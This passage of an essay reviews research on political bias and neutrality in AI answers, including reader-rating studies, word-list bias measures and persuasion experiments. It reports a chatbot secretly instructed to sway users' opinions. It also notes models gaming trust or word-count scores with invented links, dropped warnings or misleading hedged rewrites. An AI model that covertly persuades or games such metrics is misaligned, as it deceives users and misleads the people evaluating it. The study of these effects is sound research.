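None of these newer studies establishes what current models would decide. Pairing words with groups is not a decision about anyone, and a test that requires a pairing for every word gives the model no way to object to the exercise. Abdullah and Orji state that they measured probabilities, not housing decisions. The claim that models disavow prejudice while making associations that contradict the disavowal is still well supported. But the evidence that these associations change who gets a flat or goes to prison still comes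 mainly from experiments with models that have since been replaced.

### Ruling on an appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a realistic simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came from a war crimes case in the former Yugoslavia and had four versions. The defendant was portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question) or departed from it.

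Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way in an earlier run of the experiment, but the professional judges were influenced by the defendant's character, and precedent had less effect on them. The sample of judges is small, with 31 spread over four versions, and the comparison covers only one unusual case.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to take sympathy into account, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two lawyers lightly edited. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

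This is the clearest case so far of a model being impartial in a stated respect. Exchanging a sympathetic defendant for an unsympathetic one did not change GPT-4o's ruling on the appeal. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what drives its decisions. In this case, the experiment confirmed GPT-4o's explanation that sympathy was irrelevant.

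But the ruling rests on a contestable view of a judge's role. Formalists think that a judge should apply the legal rules and ignore everything else. Realists reply that judges have always also weighed fairness, consequences and circumstances, whatever they write in their opinions. Coan and Surden (2025), in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, connect the "seeming neutrality and objectivity" of AI legal analysis with a formalist hope, going back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of making judging less subjective. A formalist would see GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy as a virtue that the human judges lacked, while a realist would think the model left out something a good judge would consider.

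Posner leans towards the realists. In a further experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, AI models followed the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. He suggested that even this could be a weakness in the models, since law students are just as rigid, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. That argument is incomplete. Experience may teach judges when a rule would produce an injustice, but it may also teach them that nobody will stop them from indulging their sympathies. The experiment shows that the judges departed from precedent, but it doesn't show which of these was the reason or whether they were right to do so.

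Following precedent also does not affect all litigants equally. If earlier courts tended to side with landlords, a model that applies their rulings faithfully will too, even if the identity of the landlord has no effect on its decisions.

GPT-4o's decisions might still depend on a defendant's dialect, even though sympathetic facts didn't affect them. Those facts were stated explicitly, so the model could identify and disregard them. The defendants in Hofmann and colleagues' study differed only in how they wrote, and a model can't give reasons for disregarding that difference if it never mentions it.

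## How do readers judge whether a text is neutral?

Researchers who test models often ask readers whether an answer takes a side, since a slanted answer would mislead readers. But psychologists showed long before chatbots existed that a person's opinion about a dispute affects whether coverage of it seems fair to them.

### The hostile media effect

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American television news, 36 minutes in total, about a 1982 massacre in Beirut. Militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps, and the coverage dealt largely with how far Israel was to blame. Before watching, 68 of the students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. After watching, they rated the segments on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly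 biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of bias (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel they thought favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share they thought unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers they expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Researchers now call this tendency the *hostile media effect*.

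The students disagreed about what the programmes contained and also judged them by different standards. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for how favourable each student thought the content was, the two sides still disagreed about whether it was fair. A viewer who believes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will think a balanced report is unfair to that side. Such a viewer is sometimes right, as the critics of balanced climate coverage were.

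Within each camp, students who rated themselves more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they could think of more facts that the programmes might have included. Well-informed partisans may therefore be good at noticing when an answer leaves out facts that support their own side, without being any better at noticing omissions that hurt the other side.

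The experiment had no independent measure of fairness, so it can't show which side was right. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but neutral students who knew as much as the typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two sides. Both sides might complain even about slanted coverage, so complaints from both are weak evidence of balance, though editors sometimes treat them as proof.

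The effect also depends on how much people care. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 voters, and 66 percent thought the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89 percent thought it ran against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed particular articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people still felt strongly about either man.

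### Do both parties see the same slant in AI answers?

Republicans and Democrats both saw nearly all the AI models they were tested on as biased towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. The participants made 180,126 evaluations. The hostile media effect alone would lead Republicans to think that models lean left and Democrats to think that they lean right, so it cannot fully explain complaints about AI.

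Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. Respondents perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. The models from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, had the second-strongest perceived slant.

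The Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of this result, because hostility towards the other side can't explain why they saw a slant towards their own. But the ratings don't show how well readers detect a hidden slant. One of the answers, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, obviously took a side. It said that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

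The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. Respondents, particularly Republicans, then perceived less slant, and they rated the answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall writes that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most.

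It is unclear whether readers were responding to changes in the answers' substance or in their wording. When asked about the death penalty, one of Google's models now gave strong arguments from both sides. But the neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", which a model can add to a one-sided answer without changing its argument.

In an experiment reported in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini softened left-leaning opinion articles from the broadcaster MSNBC by replacing words that might put off conservatives, while leaving the arguments unchanged. Conservative readers responded no differently to the softened articles than to the originals. They may have been reacting to how the articles framed the issue, which suggests that calm wording alone does not make an argument seem neutral. However, these were opinion articles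 with an obvious point of view, and readers may find it harder to recognise the framing of a short factual summary.

The same experiment gives a reason not to replace human readers with models. When o3-mini simulated readers with the same backgrounds and attitudes as the human participants, it did respond to the softened wording on every measure. A developer who relied on simulated readers would have concluded that the edits worked.

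Hall accepts that perceptions are an imperfect standard. According to Harrison, Hall warns that people may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. Neutral answers might also reinforce the status quo, which would itself be a slant.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible and to the same degree. They call this *maximum equal approval*, and for two sides they compute it as follows:

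> y* = the answer in P with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. P is the *Pareto frontier*, which excludes an answer if some other answer does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. Without this exclusion, the formula could select an answer that both sides hated equally.

They tested the definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts. Some were neutrally worded and others were angry or leading. Each question had eight answers of about 150 words. Five were *default* answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, with no instruction on what position to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one against it, and a *balanced*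 one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs.

The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer about each issue on seven statements, without knowing which model had written the answer. This produced 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The table gives averages over the 20 issues, where "conservative" and "liberal" refer to a person's position on that issue.

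| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
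| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Grok's default answers show why the Pareto frontier matters. The average gap between the two sides was as small for these answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced answers better. Grok's answers were on the frontier for one of the 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced answers.

For four of the five models, the default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and the gap was largest for GPT. This broadly agrees with the 2025 study, except that Grok showed almost no overall lean in this one. The two studies tested different versions of Grok and asked readers different questions, so the results don't conflict. The lean also varied a lot by topic. On school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives.

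People approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued for their own side. The average drop in approval was less than 10 percent on both sides, but conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote that there were no two sides to school vouchers and that supporters were wrong. Such objections probably explain much of the drop, but the researchers' only reason for ruling out bias in the balanced answers is that each side got its own paragraph. One paragraph can still argue its case better than another of equal length, and an opponent of abortion who thought his side's case was badly put would also have rated the answer lower.

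These results are more encouraging than Stray had expected. Stray (2025) first proposed the idea in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, where he wrote that the hostile media effect might limit even the best answer about the war in Gaza to 20 percent approval from each side. In the later study, every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so the typical response to a balanced answer was mild approval, and a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of people approved. The later study also didn't cover Gaza, and most of its participants were probably less involved in the disputes than the students whom Vallone and colleagues recruited from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli associations.

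### Do people rate fairness separately from agreement?

Besides approval, participants rated whether an answer was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. They also said whether they could trust the AI and would use it again. The ratings on all seven statements rose and fell together. Earlier studies of newspapers similarly found that readers rate accuracy, fairness and completeness much alike, although the three differ in meaning. Stray and colleagues conclude that their seven statements measured a single attitude, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval".

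People rated an answer that argued for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, with an average difference of at most 2 percent. The researchers had told the model to write the one-sided answers without disclaimers and to state the arguments as facts. These fairness ratings are therefore a poor measure of even-handedness, though some participants may have taken "fair" to mean only "reasonable".

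The statement about bias has a different weakness. It covered only bias *against my view*, so a reader who noticed that an answer was heavily biased in favour of her view could truthfully disagree with the statement. Its ratings also correlated least with those of the other statements. That might mean that people judge bias partly independently of the other qualities they rated, or only that negatively worded statements confuse them.

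Participants also explained in a sentence or two what they liked or disliked, and a model sorted these comments by the reasons given. Among the answers people liked, 78 percent of the one-sided ones and 88 percent of the balanced ones drew praise for a calm and respectful tone. Only 14 percent of the one-sided ones drew praise for presenting both sides, compared with 66 percent of the balanced ones. So tone hardly distinguished one-sided answers from balanced ones, though people who commented on the arguments could often tell the difference. About half of the answers people disliked drew complaints of one-sidedness, but at most 8 percent drew complaints of cherry-picked facts or missing counterevidence. These percentages are rough because the model may have applied labels too freely.

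Stray and colleagues answer the objection that approval is not impartiality by arguing, following research on conflict mediation, that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides. They would rather have one AI source that everybody trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. On this view, approval is not a stand-in for some deeper quality, and the strong correlation between approval, trust and willingness to use the AI again is encouraging.

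The researchers limit the claim to questions of value, which have no objectively correct answer, but answers to these questions also contain facts that most readers can't check. They expect people to disapprove of misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, but they leave this for future work. That pressure depends on someone from the harmed side knowing enough to object. It also fails when both sides overlook the same thing, or when the people affected are too few to count as a side.

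The choice of question also matters. Stray originally insisted on asking whether an answer fairly represents a person's view *among others*, not whether it is the text that person wants. The statement "I approve of this AI response" is closer to the question he rejected. The overall pattern was similar for all seven statements, so the choice probably made little difference to which answers won. But participants may have failed to separate the two questions, however carefully the researchers worded them.

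### Links raise trust and uncertainty lowers it

Some features of an answer affect readers' trust without affecting its accuracy. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers collected from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The nine questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased it was. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

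Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points, with no significant difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. The effect is small, but it shows a limit of reader ratings, because many people evidently gave credit for references without checking them. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor", and it resembles the newsroom rituals that Tuchman described.

Signals of uncertainty had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. When coloured highlighting showed which passages the AI was more or less confident about, trust fell by 0.16 points on average. It fell most when the highlighting marked only low-confidence passages, but it also fell when some of the colours signalled high confidence. Verbal hedges might not have the same effect, because coloured text is more conspicuous than a word like "probably". Still, a developer who trained a model to maximise this trust score would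 have a reason to add links, good or bad, and to leave out warnings about weak evidence.

People who trusted the AI's answers more also spent less time on them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the readers who trust an answer most may be among the least likely to notice its flaws.

### Can a slant change opinions without readers noticing?

An answer can seem neutral and still influence people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The chatbot's task was only to summarise, but it made the framing more positive.

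*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of calm, factual prose. Its 1,912 participants read about two events in twentieth-century American history, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. People who read GPT-4o's summaries expressed more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia's accounts. Karell, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, says this happened even when the information was accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade. He calls the effects "modest" but thinks they could add up for frequent users.

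The comparison shows that two accurate accounts of a strike can leave readers with different opinions. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o's accounts were slanted or that Wikipedia's were fairer, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include. Stray similarly argues that a change of opinion isn't in itself evidence of bias, because good arguments ought to persuade people, and a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to leave out the best evidence.

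Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, varied the slant of AI summaries, so they did not need a neutral baseline. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics, either with an AI summary that emphasised health benefits or harms, or with no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers moved towards the position of the summary they saw. Placing the summary at the top of the page strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on support for policies. Readers also thought the summaries more useful when they emphasised harms.

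These experiments all presented people with a text, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. It is the strongest experiment so far on unnoticed influence in everyday use. They built a chatbot, paid people to use it for four weeks and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the subject at the end.

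The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the difference is that 40 percent of users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even users who did receive the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained discussion.

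Perceived bias is a poor guide to how much a text influences its readers. Users of the secretly instructed chatbot rated it slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were less willing to recommend it but trusted it just as much. A company that looked only at its own users' ratings could not have detected so small a difference, because it would have had no comparison group. People rated the open conversation as far more biased, yet it changed their opinions far more.

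The experiment is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into unrelated conversations, but less so about slanted summaries. A user who asks for an overview of basic income has already raised the subject, and the slant would run through the whole answer rather than an aside. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources might have a larger effect than their instructions did. They also chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change, so the same instructions would probably have even less effect on a subject like abortion.

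### What a high rating establishes

Ratings can show that an answer is acceptable to every side if researchers question people on each side and report their ratings separately. A summary of the deposit dispute that both landlord and tenant accept may help them settle, while a better-reasoned one won't if the tenant refuses to read it. Ratings can also detect open advocacy, at least when its opponents do the rating. In the study by Stray and colleagues, answers that argued for one side scored below 0.5 with the other.

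Ratings can't establish that an answer's facts are right or that its author chose them well. Suppose a chatbot merged the two rent-control replies. Existing tenants and newcomers might both approve, with good reason to prefer the merged answer to either reply alone. But both groups would probably miss that it still left out the landlords' losses. To find out whether the omission matters to readers, a researcher would have to tell them about it and ask them to rate the answer again.

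## What can word lists measure, and what do they miss?

Two readers with different politics may rate the same answer differently, but a computer that counts its words will get the same result every time. A *word-list measure* is a score that a program computes by counting words or phrases from a fixed list. Most of these measures involve four steps:

1. Build the list. A researcher can write it by hand or extract it from data, such as the speeches of two parties.
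2. Count how often the listed words appear in a text.
3. Normalise the count, usually by dividing it by the length of the text, so that long texts don't score higher just for being long.
4. Turn the result into a score, for example by subtracting one side's rate from the other's.

A 400-word answer with six listed words has a rate of 1.5 per 100 words. The calculation is indisputable, but people can disagree about which words belong on the list and what rate counts as neutral.

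### Phrases that one party prefers

Conservative opponents of the US federal tax on dead people's assets named it the "death tax". In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used differences like this to score the news coverage of 433 American daily newspapers. In simplified form, their method was:

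1. They counted the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 record of congressional speeches, separately for each party.
2. They dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and extremely common ones. From the rest they kept the 1,000 that the parties used most unequally. A plain ratio would have favoured phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat ever said, so they used a statistic (Pearson's chi-squared) that also depends on how often a phrase occurs.
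3. For each phrase, they estimated how its share of a politician's speech changed with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that politician's constituency.
4. They found the vote share that best fitted each newspaper's own mix of phrases.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's score estimates how Republican a newspaper's constituency would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. It agrees moderately with readers' ratings of the papers' politics (a correlation of 0.40). Among members of Congress, the correlation between scores and constituency votes was 0.61, so ideology accounts for about 37 percent (0.61 squared) of the variation in their scores. If the same holds for newspapers, the other 63 percent is noise. The score is therefore much better for finding patterns across hundreds of papers than for judging one of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that it compares newspapers with one another,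 not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

Some phrases on the list indicate a subject more than an attitude. "Rosa Parks" and "credit card" count as Democratic, and "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" as Republican. A newspaper that reports a lot on gas pipelines will score as slightly more Republican, regardless of how it covers them. The most extreme case was the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, which scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of this came from the phrase "African American", which is a strong sign of liberal politics in Congress but an ordinary description in the *Defender*. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out of their analysis.

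### Loaded words and unearned certainty

Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view and records every change they make. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected changes that editors had explained by citing this policy. In a sample of 100, they found two main kinds of bias. *Framing bias* (57 percent) comes from words that praise, condemn or belong to one side of a dispute. *Epistemological bias* (43 percent) comes from words that make a claim seem more or less certain than it is.

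| Kind of bias | Original | Editor's replacement | What the original adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Forces "liberated" part of Jerusalem | "captured" | One side's view of the event |
| Framing | "fantastic" reproductions | "accurate" | Praise |
| Epistemological | Research "revealed" an effect | "indicated" | An assumption that the effect is real |
| Epistemological | A man "claimed" something | "stated" | Doubt about whether it is true |

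A word list can't show whether "revealed" is biased, because that depends on whether the research was right. If all competent researchers accept the result, "revealed" is fair, and "claimed" would cast undeserved doubt on it. Recasens and colleagues found that one editor removed "pointed out" from an article and another added "points out" to a different article, both in the name of neutrality.

They then tested whether a program could find the word that an editor had changed in each of 230 sentences. Using Wikipedia's list of words to avoid, it found the word in only 10 percent of the sentences, and using an established list of subjective words, in 17 percent. A program that combined several lists with information about the surrounding words reached 34 percent. People found the task almost as hard, and the most common answer among ten people was right for 37 percent of the sentences.

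Recasens and colleagues also compiled a list of 654 words that editors had repeatedly changed. It includes "abortion", "same-sex" and "execute", which a neutral article on those subjects could hardly avoid, and it added little to the program's accuracy on new sentences. Programs that learn from whole sentences do better. In *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, Hube and Fetahu (2018) report that people had labeled 92 percent of the statements their classifier flagged as biased, a large improvement on methods based on word lists.

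Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, trained programs to rewrite biased sentences. They gathered about 180,000 pairs of sentences from before and after Wikipedia's neutrality edits, and trained the programs on the pairs in which the editor had changed a single word. One program changed the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician", which is an improvement because "exposed" assumes that the charge is true. People who compared original and rewritten sentences, without knowing which was which, generally thought the rewritten ones less biased.

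Other edits removed information. In a sentence about a man's "exploitation" of leased labour, the Wikipedia editor had changed the word to "use", and the program changed it to "actions". When the researchers directed the program to edit "massacre", it turned the Lapa massacre into the "Lapa incident". If soldiers massacred people, "incident" is vaguer but no fairer. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that a better system would need to know when an assumption is true. They also note that one-word edits made up only about a quarter of their data and were probably among the simplest cases.

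### Hedges, passives and reporting verbs

Some lists count signs that a writer is keeping a distance from a claim, such as passive verbs that don't mention who acted, verbs that introduce quotations, and hedges. The density of performed hesitancy markers in Bakhshi's study is a measure of this type.

*Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (Hu, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examined 6.7 million quotations from politicians that 989 American news outlets published between 2013 and 2020. It sorted reporting verbs into 32 objective ones, such as "say" and "tell", and 152 non-objective ones, such as "boast", "claim" and "admit", and calculated how often each outlet used the non-objective verbs.

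The most partisan outlets used non-objective verbs most. Those on the left used them nearly two percentage points more often for Republicans than for Democrats, and those on the right did the reverse. This is a large gap, about a third of the overall rate. Over the seven years, outlets near the centre also increased their use of these verbs by 14 to 21 percent.

Outlets might use different verbs because they quote different remarks. A boast, for example, is more likely to be reported with "boasted". Hu and colleagues therefore looked separately at about a million quotations that outlets on both sides had printed. Left and centre-left outlets still used non-objective verbs about 0.75 points more often for Republicans, while right and centre-right outlets showed no significant difference. Because the remarks were the same, this is good evidence of slanted wording by left-leaning outlets.

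The evidence of a general decline in objectivity is weaker. Donald Trump supplied almost 16 percent of the quotations, and without him the overall increase was no longer significant. The verbs may have changed partly because he spoke differently from other politicians, and the list cannot distinguish an accurate "boasted" from an unfair one. It counts "note" as objective, although "she noted that crime had risen" implies that crime did rise. It also ignores adverbs, so it would count "said aggressively" as objective, though Hu and colleagues found such phrases uncommon.

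### What word counts find in AI text

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared AI text with the language of Congress. He extracted 1,000 two-word phrases favoured by each party from speeches made between 2010 and 2022. He then had 20 chatbots write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and calculated:

> score = distance from Democratic speeches − distance from Republican speeches

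"Distance" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the phrases occur in identical proportions and grows as the proportions differ. A negative score means the text is closer to the Democrats' speeches. All 20 chatbots, which date from 2024 or earlier, had negative scores.

Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. This shows that the method can rank outlets from left to right, but not that a score of zero is neutral. If every outlet's score moved the same distance to the left, the correlation would still be 0.80. Rozado suggests that such a shift could arise because Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", in which case plain prose would tend to score as Democratic. His three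 other methods, including political questionnaires, also placed most of the chatbots left of centre, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

One of his checks is particularly useful because the model's political leaning was known in advance. RightwingGPT is an experimental model that its developer trained on right-leaning text. A model grader judged that its policy recommendations leaned right, but RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Someone with only the phrase score would have concluded that a deliberately partisan model was close to the centre.

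Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used a simpler measure. They gave ChatGPT accounts a set of typically Republican or Democratic opinions, asked each account eight questions on other subjects, and compared the answers by word overlap:

> Jaccard similarity = words that appear in both answers ÷ words that appear in either

Answers to a user who stated no opinions most resembled answers to a user with Democratic opinions. The "Republican" user saw the words "economy" and "local" more often, while the "Democratic" user saw more of "democracy" and "global". Vocabulary can therefore reveal a difference in emphasis, but eight questions are too few to show how large or common it is.

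Startari (2025), in *The Grammar of Objectivity*, proposes a "Simulated Neutrality Index" for text that sounds impartial because its grammar hides who decided something and why. "Treatment is advised", for example, doesn't tell the patient who advises it. The index is an average:

> INS = (P + N + M) / 3

P is the rate of passive clauses with no named agent, N is the rate of abstract nouns such as "implementation", and M is the share of sentences with impersonal phrases such as "it is advisable". P and N are rescaled from 0 to 1, and a result of 0.60 or more means "high risk".

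The proposal has little validation. Startari reports that 64 percent of 600 medical texts and 57 percent of 400 legal texts from GPT-4 and Llama 2 were high-risk, but these figures come from two different scores, one for naming agents and one for citing sources. Startari also writes in one passage that more than 62 percent of sentences had a passive with no agent, but in another that 62 percent had a passive of any kind and 78 percent of those lacked an agent, which would put agentless passives in only 48 percent of sentences. The published procedure is for Spanish text, and the annex that should describe the sample is a glossary.

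Startari did not ask readers whether high-scoring texts seemed neutral, or check whether the judgments in those texts favoured anyone. In *LLMs Are Faking Neutrality, and Now We Can Measure It*, a summary of the work, Startari writes that the flagged texts contained no factual errors. A high score may be a good reason to ask who made a decision, but it isn't evidence that the decision was partial.

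### Scoring the two rent-control answers

The two rent-control replies reach opposite conclusions from the same research. An invented list with one part for each type of measure shows how they would score:

- Partisan phrases: "housing justice" and "corporate landlords" for the tenants' side, "price controls" and "government overreach" for the landlords'.
- Loaded words: "greedy", "cruel", "absurd", "disastrous", "lied" and "forged".
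- Hedges: "suggests", "estimate" (or "estimated"), "about", "some" and "may".

Suppose a text counts as neutral if its partisan phrases balance and it has fewer than one loaded word and at least five hedges per 100 words.

| | "Helps tenants stay in their homes" | "Reduces the supply of rental housing" |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 words | 80 words |
| Partisan phrases (tenants' − landlords') | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
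| Loaded words per 100 | 0 ÷ 87 × 100 = 0 | 0 ÷ 80 × 100 = 0 |
| Hedges per 100 | 6 ÷ 87 × 100 = 6.9 | 6 ÷ 80 × 100 = 7.5 |
| Result | Neutral | Neutral |

Each of the two replies contains six hedges and none of the other listed words or phrases. The choice of outcome doesn't affect the scores.

A better list might catch some of the difference. One built from speeches about housing would probably include "supply" as a landlords' word, and the second reply would then score as slightly pro-landlord. But a tenants' leaflet demanding a larger supply of public housing would too. Adding ordinary words to a list helps it detect more slants but also causes more mistakes like the one about the *Chicago Defender*.

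### An accurate sentence that fails

Suppose that in the deposit dispute the landlord admits he never paid a cleaner and made the receipt himself. A model writes:

> The landlord lied about the cleaning and forged the receipt.

Two of the ten words are on the loaded list, so the sentence scores 20 per 100, far above the limit. The program also finds one hedge, because it can't tell the "about" in "lied about" from the "about" in "about 15 percent". A cautious editor might replace the sentence with this one:

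> Some questions may remain about the landlord's account of the cleaning.

This sentence has no loaded words and three listed hedges in eleven words, so it passes easily. It is also misleading, because the landlord has confessed and no such questions remain. There is good reason to list "lied" and "forged", since they are often unfair in a dispute, but here they are the most accurate words available.

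### Omissions leave no words to count

A word list can't detect a fact that a text leaves out, so a researcher has to compare the text with its source. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) did this for AI summaries of debates in the European Parliament. Whether a summary included a speaker depended systematically on when they spoke, which language they used and which party they belonged to. Claude models in particular covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely than speeches from other parties.

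*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also controlled the input by giving models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles in random order. About a third of the summaries should therefore have leaned each way, but between 49.5 and 56.4 percent of those from the Llama 3 models leaned right. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, by contrast, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that summaries from nine newer models clustered around the political centre when a single automated evaluator scored them. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't contradict each other. A centrist score doesn't show whether a summary kept what it should have from the article.

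Journalists' own definitions of subjectivity can also overlook omissions. Baris Schlicht, Khellaf and Altiok (2023), in *DWReCO at CheckThat! 2023*, drew up a checklist after interviewing editors at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. By this checklist, a subjective text might be emotional, prejudiced, partisan, derogatory or exaggerated, or involve propaganda. These qualities suit the paper's task of classifying single sentences, but none concerns what the rest of the article leaves out.

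### Where word lists work well

Word lists are very good at finding loaded vocabulary in collections too large for anyone to read. No team of readers could have sorted the verbs in 6.7 million quotations. A developer could also run a list on every answer a chatbot gives at almost no cost. The results are repeatable, so the developer can compare this month's model with last month's without worrying that the raters have changed.

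Word lists are also transparent. Gentzkow and Shapiro could explain the *Chicago Defender*'s strange score because they could see which phrase caused it. A classifier that learns from whole sentences is usually more accurate, but finding out why it flagged a particular sentence is much harder. If a housing charity objects to a list including "corporate landlords", it can ask for a new count without that phrase.

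Comparisons of word choice are most reliable when the content is the same, as in the million quotations that outlets on both sides printed. If a chatbot writes that Republicans "claimed" and Democrats "explained" when their statements are equally well supported, counting the reporting verbs will reveal the pattern sooner than most readers would notice it.

### Training a model to lower its score

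A developer who trusts such a score may be tempted to train a model on it, for example by rewarding each answer as follows:

> reward = quality rating − penalty × loaded words per 100 words

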